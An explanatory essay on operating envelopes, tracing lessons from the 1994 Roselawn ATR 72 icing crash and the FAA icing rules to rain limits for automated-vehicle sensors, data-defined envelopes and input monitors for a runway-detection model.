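On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72, was circling at 10,000 feet near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land in Chicago. The air was a few degrees below freezing. The NTSB used weather radar to estimate that the water drops there ranged from about 100 to 2,000 microns. In a joint review, FAA and French specialists estimated a range of about 40 to 400 microns. Even with radar and months to work, investigators disagreed fivefold about the largest drops, though both ranges extend far beyond 50 microns.

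A drop ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much water, so it freezes more slowly and can spread back along the wing before it freezes. The ATR 72 removed ice with boots, inflatable tubes that crack it off the front of the wing. The boots covered the first 7% of the wing's upper surface, measured from front to back. When its manufacturer, ATR, later flew the aircraft behind a tanker spraying large drops, a jagged ridge of ice formed at 8 to 9%, just behind the boots.

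The crew had extended the flaps while circling, which lowered the nose and probably helped the ridge to grow on top of the wing. When controllers cleared them to descend, the aircraft gathered speed, a warning sounded because it was too fast for the flaps, and the crew retracted them, which raised the nose. The air behind the ridge then separated from the wing near the right aileron, one of the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, and the change in pressure moved the ailerons. The autopilot disconnected, and the ailerons swung fully within a quarter of a second. The aircraft hit a soybean field about 25 seconds later.

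The pilots knew they had ice. One said "I'm showing some ice now" about nine minutes before they lost control, and the first officer remarked on it again with two minutes left. Neither seemed worried, understandably, since regulators had approved the aircraft for icing, the de-icing boots were running and they could not see the ridge. The stall warning did not help, because ATR had set it for the kind of ice found inside Appendix C. With the flaps retracted, it would sound when the wing met the air at 11.2 degrees, but the ailerons moved at about 5 degrees.

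### The quarrel over who should have known

The NTSB mainly blamed ATR, for not fully disclosing what it knew about freezing rain and drizzle, and the French aviation authority, the DGAC, for weak oversight. It also found that the FAA's icing rules had contributed. France's accident investigators, the BEA, rejected these findings in comments that the NTSB printed as a second volume of the report. The BEA thought the crew had lost control after a long flight in freezing drizzle "well beyond the aircraft's certification envelope". In its view, the crew had also used a flap setting that the manuals did not provide for and given the ice too little attention. The BEA accepted, however, that regulators everywhere had underestimated freezing drizzle.

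The NTSB and the BEA disagreed about what ATR had learned from earlier incidents. In 1988 a smaller ATR 42 had rolled suddenly at Mosinee, Wisconsin, and ATR's analysis found that ice behind the boots had changed the forces on the ailerons. The NTSB thought that ATR therefore understood the danger. The BEA held that Mosinee and most of the later incidents were stalls that occurred after crews failed to use the icing procedures, and that nobody had identified the aileron problem until the tests after Roselawn. The answer depends on how one interprets old flight recordings, and it was still in dispute when ATR (1999) petitioned the NTSB to change its conclusions.

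The other dispute was over the warnings. The BEA pointed out that ATR had told airlines to avoid prolonged freezing rain and had warned that the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft roll. The NTSB replied that ATR had sent out nothing explaining how pilots could recognise the condition. The ATR 42's manual included an instruction to avoid freezing rain, but the ATR 72's did not. An ATR executive called the omission unintentional.

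The NTSB is more convincing in this second argument. The cloud was probably well beyond the envelope, but investigators needed radar data and calculations to show it. Since the crew couldn't see the envelope's boundary, the BEA could not fairly criticise them for crossing it, though it could fairly criticise how they handled the ice they did see.

After Mosinee, ATR proposed additions to the ATR 42's manuals, but the DGAC did not require them because they dealt with a condition outside the certification envelope. When a pilots' union complained in 1989 that crews still could not tell when they had left the envelope, the FAA answered that freezing rain was rare, occurred at low altitude and was easy to forecast. After the accident near Roselawn, scientists ran one of the best available weather models for that afternoon, and it showed no freezing rain or drizzle in the area.

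In 1981, the NTSB had already asked the FAA to give pilots icing limits based on water content and drop size. The FAA declined because it believed it already tested aircraft against "the full icing envelope expected in nature". That belief was wrong, but the limits might not have helped, because a pilot with no instrument for measuring drop size could not have followed them.

### Leave when you see this

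ATR extended the boots from 7% to 12.5% of the way back across the wing, and US airlines fitted the larger boots to every ATR by June 1995. This gave crews more time if they met large drops by accident. It did not extend the approved envelope, so crews still needed to know when to leave those conditions.

In the tanker tests, large drops had formed ice in a distinctive pattern on the rear part of the cockpit's side window, a possible cue for pilots. ATR described such signs in a new brochure for pilots. In 1996 the FAA did the same for other propeller aircraft, issuing directives that listed visual cues such as ice on top of the wing behind the boots. A crew that saw one had to ask at once for a route or altitude that would take them out of the icing.

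These cues are imperfect proxies for drop size. The NTSB noted incidents in which ice formed behind the boots while the side window stayed clear. A pilot who treats a clear window as proof of safety could therefore be in the same danger as the Roselawn crew.

The joint review proposed a stricter approach. A manufacturer would have to show either that large drops were harmless to the aircraft for any length of time, or that the aircraft could survive them long enough for the crew to notice and escape. In the second case, it would also have to give the crew a positive means of identifying the drops, a safe way out and a sign that the ice had gone.

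Nearly twenty years later, FAA (2014) turned a similar choice into law. Appendix O describes freezing drizzle and freezing rain. For drizzle, FAA (2016) sets the largest drops at 100 to 500 microns, at altitudes from sea level to 22,000 feet. A manufacturer can choose among three ways to comply:

- show that the aircraft can detect any Appendix O conditions and then fly safely while it leaves all icing;
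- show that it can fly safely in a chosen part of Appendix O, and can detect and leave the rest;
- show that it can fly safely in all of it.

The rule covers aircraft with a maximum take-off weight below 60,000 pounds. It also covers heavier aircraft with reversible flight controls, like those on the ATR 72, in which air pressure on a control surface pushes back on the pilot's controls. It applies when a manufacturer seeks approval for flight in icing, so it did not change aircraft already in service. The first option requires "a means to detect" the conditions, according to the FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022). In principle, this closes the gap that Roselawn exposed.

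Testers now have trouble with the condition too. Hood and Douglas of Boeing write in *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* that engineers lack validated tools for much of Appendix O, especially for drops above 40 microns. Manufacturers can compare a new aircraft with older ones that have flown safely for years, but this does not work for a design unlike any of them.

### "Known icing conditions"

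Many manuals for small private aircraft say that the aircraft is not approved for flight in "known icing conditions", but no regulation defined the phrase. In June 2006 an FAA regional office answered a question about it from Robert Miller. According to Flying, a pilots' magazine, the office said that flying through cloud near or below freezing counted as flight in known icing conditions and was "a violation whether the aircraft accretes ice or not".

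A pilot with a thermometer could have checked most of that rule, but it would have grounded many small aircraft for much of the winter, often needlessly, since many cold clouds leave no ice. The letter also counted high relative humidity, and AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #109* objected that pilots cannot forecast it. The article raised the concern that pilots would stop reporting ice, too, presumably because a report would amount to admitting they had broken the rule.

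The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association asked the FAA to withdraw the letter. The FAA published a draft replacement in 2007 and received many comments. The letter stood until Long (2008), in *Legal Interpretation of Known Icing Conditions*, withdrew it as an error.

The final interpretation, FAA (2009), separates "known ice", which a pilot or sensor has detected on the aircraft, from "known icing conditions". Icing conditions are known if all the available information would lead "a reasonable and prudent pilot" to expect ice to stick to the aircraft on the planned route. This includes temperatures, forecasts and other pilots' reports, though a forecast for a wide area is usually too vague by itself. The FAA would also consider whether the pilot had planned a way out and used it.

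The FAA rejected a simpler test that would have banned flight only where someone had already detected ice forming. The official pilots' manual defined the phrase that way at the time, but the FAA considered this definition too narrow and warned that by the time ice sticks to an unprotected aircraft, it may be too late to act.

The 2009 test settled what the phrase means, but it does not give pilots a measurable threshold. Two careful pilots can read the same forecast and disagree, and neither can be certain before take-off what an official will decide afterwards. The test's advantage is that officials judge pilots on information the pilots could have obtained. It would not have helped the Roselawn crew, who were allowed to fly in icing and needed to know which kind of icing they were in.

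### Does the cue come in time?

A cue works only if it appears early enough for the operator to recognise it and leave the condition. The pilots at Roselawn probably had enough time. They noticed ice nine minutes before they lost control. The air was above freezing below 7,000 to 8,000 feet, so they could have reached it in two or three minutes by descending from 10,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute. They did not know that this ice meant they should leave, and the NTSB thought they probably would have left if they had known.

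But they were already descending towards warmer air when they retracted the flaps and lost control. An instruction to leave also has to include how to leave safely.

Nobody knows how often icing cues come too late, because investigators mostly see the cases that went wrong. The same is true of late visibility warnings in Tesla's driver assistance. The earlier ATR incidents suggest that luck mattered. Those aircraft lost a lot of speed before they rolled, which pilots can normally recognise, and their crews recovered, but Flight 4184 lost very little speed before it rolled.

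An AI developer can measure before release how often a cue that operators can see would fail to warn them in time. Suppose an automated shuttle's cameras fail in rain with large drops, and the supervisor on board cannot measure drop size. The developer tells the supervisor to stop the shuttle when water streaks across the camera display. In 200 test runs that end in failure, the streaks appear in 180, and in 150 of those they appear at least ten seconds before the failure. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the streaks and stop the shuttle, then even a supervisor who always obeys the cue would get too little warning or none in 50 of the 200 runs, or 25%. The developer should publish that percentage next to the limit on drop size, along with how often the streaks appear in harmless rain.

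## How should a limit be written when the available number predicts performance poorly?

Rain rate is a poor guide to how well a radar or other sensor will work, but it is the obvious number to use in an automated vehicle's rain limit because weather services publish it. A developer can still use it if they state the period and area over which it is averaged, leave a margin for what it does not capture, and specify what the vehicle should be able to do below the limit. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, which have spent years comparing sensors with detailed weather records at Cardington.

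### One rain rate, many radar losses

Vehicle radars commonly work at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.9 mm. Raindrops are close enough to that size to absorb and scatter the beam strongly, and how strongly depends heavily on the size of each drop.

A drop's contribution to the rain rate depends on its volume and how fast it falls. Jones, Dudley and colleagues (2020), in *Proof of Concept Study*, use a formula in which this contribution grows as the diameter to the power of 3.67, so one 2 mm drop adds as much to the rate as about 13 drops of 1 mm. But the large drop has only four times the cross-section of a small one, and it removes energy from the beam with different efficiency. The radar may therefore lose different amounts of signal to one large drop and to 13 small ones, even though a gauge gives the same reading for both.

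To see how much this matters in real rain, the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory took drop sizes recorded at Cardington and by 14 instruments elsewhere in the UK. From each record they calculated the rain rate and the loss for a 77 GHz radar. They compared the results with a standard 1948 formula that infers the mix of drop sizes from the rain rate alone. Their chart marks half and twice the loss given by the formula. They describe the losses at a given rain rate as having a "very wide spread", but do not give a single figure for it.

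None of the Cardington points lay above the formula's curve, although some from other sites did. The researchers suspect this is because Cardington is on flat ground and does not get the rain with many small drops that forms over hills. If they are right, a developer who tested only at Cardington would set a limit too generous for hilly country.

The spread matters mainly near the boundary, since a radar with plenty of signal to spare can lose twice as much as expected and still work. Water on the sensor's cover or on the target could make the spread matter in lighter rain too.

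### Three targets in the same weather

Drop size can't explain everything that happens to a sensor. On 20 October 2022, Cardington had torrential rain in the early morning, then more moderate rain, and later fog. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, was pointed at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 m away.

The three targets were in practically the same weather, but at the same moment it could strengthen the lidar's return from one, weaken the return from another and leave the third unchanged. The researchers think that water on the surfaces and small differences in viewing angle had a large effect. Condensation probably caused a drop in the signal at about 17:00, as the equipment cooled.

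One day's record from three targets shows that even a complete description of the weather may not determine how a sensor responds. It can't show how often this happens, and a weaker return doesn't necessarily mean a vehicle would miss an object.

### Fifty millimetres an hour over what area?

A rain gauge collects water through a small opening for about a minute. A weather radar estimates the rain over about a square kilometre almost instantly, and a vehicle's sensor measures along a narrow beam tens of metres long. All three can give a rate in millimetres per hour. Heavy rain often falls in small, intense patches, so an average over a large area can be far below the rate in front of a car.

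To work out how this could affect a limit, Jones and colleagues simulated the rain within a square 2 km across, using the pattern of variation from a storm that hit London and south-east England on 23 June 2016. The rain averaged 50 mm/h over the square.

They then imagined a car whose radar must detect objects 200 m ahead. Tests have shown that the radar works as long as rain weakens its signal by no more than 9 decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 3 dB of loss halves the signal. If the rain fell evenly at 50 mm/h, the loss over 200 m out and back would be 8.88 dB, just within the limit. In the simulation, however, the rainfall exceeded 150 mm/h in places, and the loss along the worst 200 m was 13.90 dB. This left the radar with about a third of the signal it was known to need.

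For the radar to stay within 9 dB even along that stretch, the average over the square could be no more than 27 mm/h. A limit of 50 mm/h at the test site and one of 27 mm/h on a weather map can therefore describe the same radar. The 27 mm/h figure depends on one simulated storm and an assumed mix of drop sizes, and Jones and colleagues do not recommend it as a standard. But if a developer wrote only "rain up to 50 mm/h", drivers and investigators could use the wrong average.

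### When the boundary is uncertain too

Variation in drop size and the patchiness of rain make it unclear which weather-map reading should count as the boundary. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory compare this with driving on a road where some speed-limit signs are missing. A driver who wants to stay within the law would benefit more from extra signs than from a more accurate speedometer.

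Let x be the reading and b the best estimate of the boundary, with standard uncertainties u and w. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the vehicle is inside its envelope is

P = Φ((b − x) / √(u² + w²))

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the chance that a normally distributed value falls below a given number of standard deviations from its mean.

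Suppose the boundary is 30 mm/h and the reading is 20 mm/h, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 3 mm/h. If the developer knows the boundary exactly, the gap is 10/3 = 3.33 standard deviations, and the chance that the true value is below the boundary is 99.96%. If the boundary has an uncertainty of 8 mm/h, the combined uncertainty is √(9 + 64) = 8.5 mm/h and that chance falls to 88%.

| Uncertainty in the boundary | Chance of being inside at a reading of 20 mm/h | Highest reading that gives a 95% chance |
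|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.96% | 25 mm/h |
| 4 mm/h | 97.7% | 22 mm/h |
| 8 mm/h | 88% | 16 mm/h |

With the boundary uncertain by 8 mm/h, a much better gauge would hardly help. Cutting the uncertainty in the reading from 3 to 1 mm/h raises the chance only from 88% to 89%. Halving the uncertainty in the boundary instead raises it to 97.7%.

The meaning of the 88% depends on why the boundary is uncertain. If the true boundary moves from storm to storm because drop sizes differ, vehicles will be outside the envelope on about 12% of drives at this reading. If the developer has put the boundary in the wrong place, the same mistake affects every vehicle on every such drive, and the 12% is mostly the chance that the whole fleet is outside its envelope whenever it rains this hard. A developer should say which kind of uncertainty it means, because averaging over many drives reduces only the first kind.

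### Artificial rain and its settings

Part of the uncertainty in the boundary comes from how rain is simulated in tests. Developers can't produce natural rain on demand, so they often test sensors under sprinklers and describe the rain by the facility's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European facilities that show how much the setting can differ from the actual rain. At CARISSMA in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At the PAVIN platform in France, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h. A developer who tested at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting and declared a limit of 50 mm/h would have evidence only up to about 31 mm/h.

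More artificial rain doesn't always make a sensor perform worse. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the rain increased, but partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. A developer who tested only at 120 mm/h could have missed worse performance at a lower setting.

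Xia and colleagues propose describing artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They averaged the rate along each possible test path, giving more weight to points with realistic drops. The two best paths were equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h.

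These narrow bands could give a false sense of accuracy. They start from the standard error of the average along the path, though the method widens them if the drops are unrealistic or the sensor responds differently than it does in natural rain. The two paths scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who reports the band and the score still tells readers much more than one who reports a sprinkler setting.

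### Adding more parameters

The most direct remedy is to add the missing conditions to the limit, starting with drop size. Researchers are already collecting the necessary data. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes sensor recordings made in artificial rain and fog, with data on drop size, wind and visibility as well as rain rate.

The drawback of adding parameters is that someone has to measure each one in the tests and again on the road, where ISO 34503 expects it to be measurable. Husnoo and Jones (2023), in *The impact of drop size distribution variability and rainfall attenuation*, describe five drop-size instruments at Cardington that stand 125 m apart and each report once a minute, during which a car at 60 mph travels 1.6 km.

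Testing also takes more work. Five levels each of rain rate, drop size and wind make 125 combinations, and a facility may not be able to produce them all at useful distances. The sprinklers used for the recordings in *REHEARSE-3D* could cover 112 m at 10 mm/h but only 28 m at 50 mm/h. Limits on combinations are also hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which derives the envelope from data instead of a list, notes that one very detailed framework for describing ODDs cannot express them.

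A category can be easier to add than another measurement. PAS 1883 includes the type of rain at the urging of Jones and colleagues, because showers, weather fronts and hills tend to produce different mixes of drops. A forecaster can usually say whether to expect showers. The developer could then set a lower limit for hill rain, though the category would not help with condensation on a lidar.

### Moving the boundary inward

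The developer could instead keep the single number and lower it. In the invented case, it would declare a limit of 16 mm/h rather than 30, so that a vehicle reading exactly 16 still has a 95% chance of being inside its envelope. This needs no new instruments and is easy to explain. However, the vehicle must stop or stay parked whenever the reading is between 16 and 30 mm/h, although it could drive safely in much of that rain.

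Jones and colleagues also tried adding the margin to the estimated radar loss. They divided their simulated square into 16,384 stretches of 250 m and compared the actual loss on each with the loss estimated from the average rain rate. The actual loss was higher on about 40% of the stretches. Adding 5 dB to the estimate covered 95% of the stretches, but it means planning for a signal about a third as strong as the unadjusted estimate would give. When the weather data had a resolution of 500 m instead of 2 km, 3 dB was enough.

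The errors in these results were not symmetrical around the estimate, as they would be under a normal distribution. Fewer than half of the stretches had a higher loss than expected, but some of those losses were much higher. A developer with real data should take the margin from the observed errors, because the normal formula may understate the rare, large ones.

Lowering the limit doesn't prevent a vehicle from crossing it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a system operating near its boundary could cross it many times without detecting the change. One precaution would be to stop at 16 mm/h and resume only when the reading falls below, say, 12 mm/h.

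Weather data can be much less precise when conditions are far from the envelope's boundary. If a sensor fails only in rain that only thunderstorms can produce, Jones and colleagues would accept a forecast with no chance of thunderstorms as enough evidence that the vehicle is inside its envelope.

The developer can recover some of the lost service by testing more, since a better-known boundary needs a smaller margin, but testing takes time. After about two years of measurements at Cardington, the Met Office's *how do autonomous vehicles react to the weather* (2024) still called for more work on other locations, road surfaces and moving vehicles. Developers could share the cost of testing. TechWorks' *Modelling, Simulation and Testing of automotive perception sensors* (2026) describes a British winter programme that uses four cameras, five lidars and five radars to study how weather affects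 each technology rather than rank particular devices, so several developers could use the results.

### Measuring the sensor's own degradation

A vehicle can also monitor the effect of the weather without measuring the weather. It might track how far away it can detect road signs or other cars, and slow down as that distance shrinks. This would detect the effects of large drops, a wet sensor cover and condensation without having to tell them apart. It is also closer to what matters for the software, since the limits set for a whole system don't always match those that matter for its machine-learning component, as Dario and colleagues observe.

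*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes a metric for how a perception system performs as objects get farther away. Its test data consist of 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m, taken in clear daylight and in rain by day, at night and under street lights. Researchers can use the images to compare rain with clear weather, or day with night, but they cannot find the rain rate at which performance becomes unacceptable, because all the rain fell at 64 mm/h.

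A vehicle on the road can check its radar only when there is something to detect. If the radar detects nothing, the road may be clear or the radar may be missing something. Comparing two sensors helps only if they fail at different times, and Jones and colleagues warn that rain can weaken radar and lidar together. If both miss the car ahead in the same downpour, comparing them won't reveal the failure.

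This remedy also makes a limit less useful in some ways, because a passenger can't look up tomorrow's sensor degradation before booking a trip, and a critic can't check it afterwards without the vehicle's data. The remedy also brings back the problem with Tesla's degradation software, which gave late warnings or none in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Using both kinds of limit is probably best. With a cautious rain limit, people know in advance when the vehicle may drive, and a tested sensor monitor can stop the vehicle earlier but never allows it to continue above the rain limit.

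### NIST's Operating Envelope Specification

A list of conditions has no obvious place for margins or required performance. *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) proposes a broader format, the Operating Envelope Specification, which is a structured description of the driving environment. NIST, which published the paper, intends the specification to be used to calculate how a vehicle will perform in that environment. Developers and safety assessors could make this calculation during testing or certification. Infrastructure designers and vehicle owners and operators could check whether conditions are suitable, and a vehicle could use the same information while driving.

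*Cruising toward self-driving cars* (Griffor, 2023) compares an ODD to a vehicle's résumé and the new specification to a job description with metrics. The specification includes everything in the ODD, adds criteria for judging performance, and names the behaviours a vehicle must carry out, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. *Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Griffor, Hajjaj and colleagues, 2024) added a template for tests, and NIST says its worked example was automatic emergency braking.

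For rain, the added criteria would connect the limit to speed. In uniform rain of 50 mm/h, the radar in Jones and colleagues' example loses 8.88 dB over 200 m and 4.44 dB over 100 m. A car travelling slowly enough to need only 100 m of range could therefore operate in heavier rain. An ODD that gives one maximum rain rate and one maximum speed does not show this relationship.

The specification would encourage a developer to replace "rain up to 50 mm/h" with a claim such as "At up to 50 mph, the radar detects a stationary car at 200 m in at least 99 of 100 trials when rain averages no more than 27 mm/h over a 2 km square." If this claim were false, a critic could show it with a test car and the weather service's archive. The specification can't make rain rate a better predictor, and the developer still has to find the numbers.

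## Can the training data define the envelope?

An operating envelope normally starts with a list of conditions, but for many AI systems nobody can write a complete list. A developer could instead count an input as inside the envelope if it resembles the data used to build and test the system. A computer can check this boundary even when nobody has named the conditions. However, resemblance to that data is only a proxy for good performance, and it was a poor proxy in one test on runway images.

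### Drawing a region around the records

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a method of this kind in January 2026, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. It works on records that give a number for each condition, such as the relative altitude of two aircraft. The developer supplies records that belong inside the envelope, any that are known to lie outside, the resolution of the recording equipment, and the share of genuine cases that the envelope may wrongly exclude. The software then draws the region in five steps:

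1. Set aside a random sample of the inside records for calibration.
2. Merge any remaining records that the equipment could not reliably tell apart, so that an hour of near-identical readings does not count as many different conditions.
3. Centre a smooth bump on each record that is left, called an anchor. Its height, the affinity, is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance.
4. Add up the bumps by the formula below, and shrink those that reach too far towards the outside records.
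5. Use the calibration records to set the lowest affinity that counts as inside.

If a_i(x) is the affinity of a point x to anchor i, the combined affinity is

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

A point with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two anchors, and almost none to the rest, scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Bumps are widest where records are dense. With N anchors, their maximum width (one standard deviation) is √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbouring anchors, or about 2.6 times that gap for 1,000 anchors. As records accumulate, the gaps shrink and the region fits the data more tightly.

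Suppose the developer has set aside 99 records and accepts a 10% risk of wrongly excluding a genuine case. The software ranks the 99 records by affinity and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next genuine case arises in the same way as those 99, the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%.

The method has no matching guarantee against wrongly including a case. It ensures only that the region excludes every outside record the developer supplied. DLR also proved that the region converges on the true envelope as records accumulate, but the proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the whole envelope, and records from real operations rarely are.

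Unlike "fair weather", the region has a boundary that two people will compute identically from the same records and settings, whatever order the records are in, so they will agree on whether a case is inside.

### Tests against known envelopes

The researchers first tried the method on invented envelopes, using 1,000 anchors for each. They compared it with a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the records. They scored each result by dividing the area it shared with the true envelope by the total area the two covered. For an envelope made of two separate discs, the method scored 0.86. The hull scored 0.49 because it filled in the gap between the discs. For a ring, the scores were almost equal.

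A mixture of bell curves, a standard statistical model, was slightly better than DLR's method at separating points inside each of the five shapes from points outside. The argument for DLR's method is therefore that it is repeatable, not that it is more accurate.

The researchers then tested the method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The vertical part of the system uses the relative altitude of the two aircraft, its own aircraft's climb rate, the time to their closest approach and the last advice it gave the pilot. Engineers had already defined the permitted ranges, so the researchers could check the region drawn from 622,110 records against them. With a 10% allowance for wrongful exclusions, more than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the envelope belonged there. But it left out 41% of the points that belonged inside, and 54% for the horizontal part of the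 system.

These figures don't contradict the 10% guarantee, which covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration records. Half of the test points came from across the permitted ranges, including large areas with no calibration records.

In another test, the researchers removed every record in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds of their closest approach. A convex hull still classified 55% of new points from that region as inside the envelope. The method classified 4.2% of them that way, or 0.55% when the researchers supplied the removed records as examples of what to exclude.

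Conditions missing from the records aren't always dangerous, though, and the region drawn from the records will include conditions in which the system performs badly if the records contain them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* therefore presents the region as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, to be used alongside experts' exclusions.

### Starting from a specification

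Aircraft designers usually work in the other direction, from a written envelope to the data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine-learning component for take-off. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. By comparing their data with these limits, the designers find that they have too little from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above.

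Written limits can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the specification may leave out a normal case. The two ranges would together allow a speed of zero at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways, so the designers have to rule out that combination separately. A region drawn from real take-offs would probably get both right, but it would include any errors in the records. If someone wrongly scaled a reading of 20,000 feet to 2,000, the false point would fall well inside the envelope and look normal.

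Neither approach works for a condition that nobody recorded. The take-off envelope uses speed and altitude but not air temperature. In unusually warm air, the readings can look ordinary and still lead the model to respond in a way that suits other conditions. Collecting more records of speed and altitude would not help. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect such cases during use, since designers who could detect them would already have added temperature to the envelope.

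### How often each condition occurs

A region shows which conditions the data cover, but a model's failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. The same model can therefore have different failure rates in two places, even if the conditions in both are always inside its envelope.

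*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, illustrates this with a system that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the correct figure there is 90.7%.

Under this approach, experts list the objects and conditions that a system may meet, estimate how common each is, and describe how they depend on one another. Testers then draw cases in those proportions or re-weight the results of existing tests. They can also calculate how many cases they need. To show that a failure rate is below p₀ when they expect it to be p, with a 5% risk of each kind of wrong conclusion, they need about

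n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₀ − p)]²

For a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, n is about 3,100.

This supports a much stronger claim about performance than a region alone does. But the experts still have to list the conditions, which a data-defined envelope was meant to avoid. A developer could use both, since records that fit none of the experts' classes would show where the list is incomplete.

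### Three monitors on a runway approach

An envelope monitor has to apply the boundary during use. When it judges a case to be outside and the system declines to handle it, the case is a refused input, such as a photograph that an eye-screening system rejects as too poor to grade. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a system that locates the runway in images taken during landing:

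- **A position monitor** checks declared conditions. It compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach.
- **A familiarity monitor** measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It refuses the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- **An error monitor** checks the model's internal values. It refuses an image if they fall outside the ranges that accompanied correct detections in training.

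In the original training set, 64% of the 12,212 images lay within the declared approach limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. An envelope defined by the full training set would have included positions where nobody intended the system to work.

They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not met in training. By a strict standard for locating the runway, it made errors on 20.2% of them. For every 1,000 images, the monitors gave these results:

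| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results refused | Error rate among refused images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| Familiarity | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Error | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

If a monitor refused images at random, about 20% of the refused images would be errors. The share was barely higher for the position and familiarity monitors, and nearly twice as high for the error monitor. Together, the three refused 408 of every 1,000 images and caught 97 errors, compared with about 82 if the same number had been refused at random. The error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

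Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as one would expect from its members' separate totals. But monitors that refused images at random would also show this pattern. The researchers accept that the monitors refuse too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

The familiarity monitor was much more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest noise, the system failed on 82% of images. The familiarity monitor caught every failure, while the error monitor caught fewer than 6%. But with the weakest noise, the familiarity monitor refused almost every image, even though the system handled 68% of them correctly. As the researchers argue, a high refusal rate may be acceptable if such damage is rare.

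The familiarity monitor also missed some kinds of damage. One type of blur, at medium strength, nearly doubled the system's error rate, to 39%, but the monitor refused hardly any more images. Presumably the blur barely changed the four measured properties.

The position monitor could not detect any of the damage, because the aircraft's recorded position had not changed. The declared envelope excluded fog, but the images had no weather data, so the monitor could not apply that limit.

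### Familiar does not mean correct

The results for the familiarity monitor on undamaged images fit in a two-by-two table, again for every 1,000 images:

| | Handled correctly | Handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 648 | 161 |
| Unfamiliar | 150 | 41 |

The system failed on 19.9% of familiar images and 21.5% of unfamiliar ones, a difference that could be due to chance. About four-fifths of its errors were on familiar images. A runway can have ordinary brightness and plenty of edges and still be hard to locate because a nearby road looks like it. The system handled most unfamiliar images correctly, so refusing them greatly reduced how often it could be used and made it only slightly safer.

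These numbers are for one deliberately simple monitor. Researchers have proposed many measures of familiarity, and a better one might separate good results from bad ones more clearly. The objections to data-defined envelopes are partly about whether any such measure could be good enough.

### Distance from what?

Someone has to choose the features a computer uses to compare two inputs. In DLR's collision-avoidance example, the calculation treats bearings as ordinary numbers, so it calculates a difference of 358 degrees between 179° and −179°, which are only two degrees apart. An engineer can spot that mistake, but an equivalent one is much harder to spot in the thousands of values that a neural network computes from an image.

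Using the network's own values has another drawback, because training selects them for the task and not for recognising novelty. A network that tells cats from dogs may respond to ears and snouts, so a toy with the right ears could look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that common detectors find unusual features or low confidence, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity.

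Having many features also makes an envelope harder to define from data. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) notes that image models often have about a million input dimensions and only sparse data to cover them, so one can hardly tell whether a new image lies between known examples or beyond them. Even with only five dimensions, DLR's method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside one invented envelope when it used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Calibrating the threshold seems to fix much of this. In separate tests with calibrated thresholds, which included the same five-dimensional shape, the method correctly rejected at least 93.6% of outside points.

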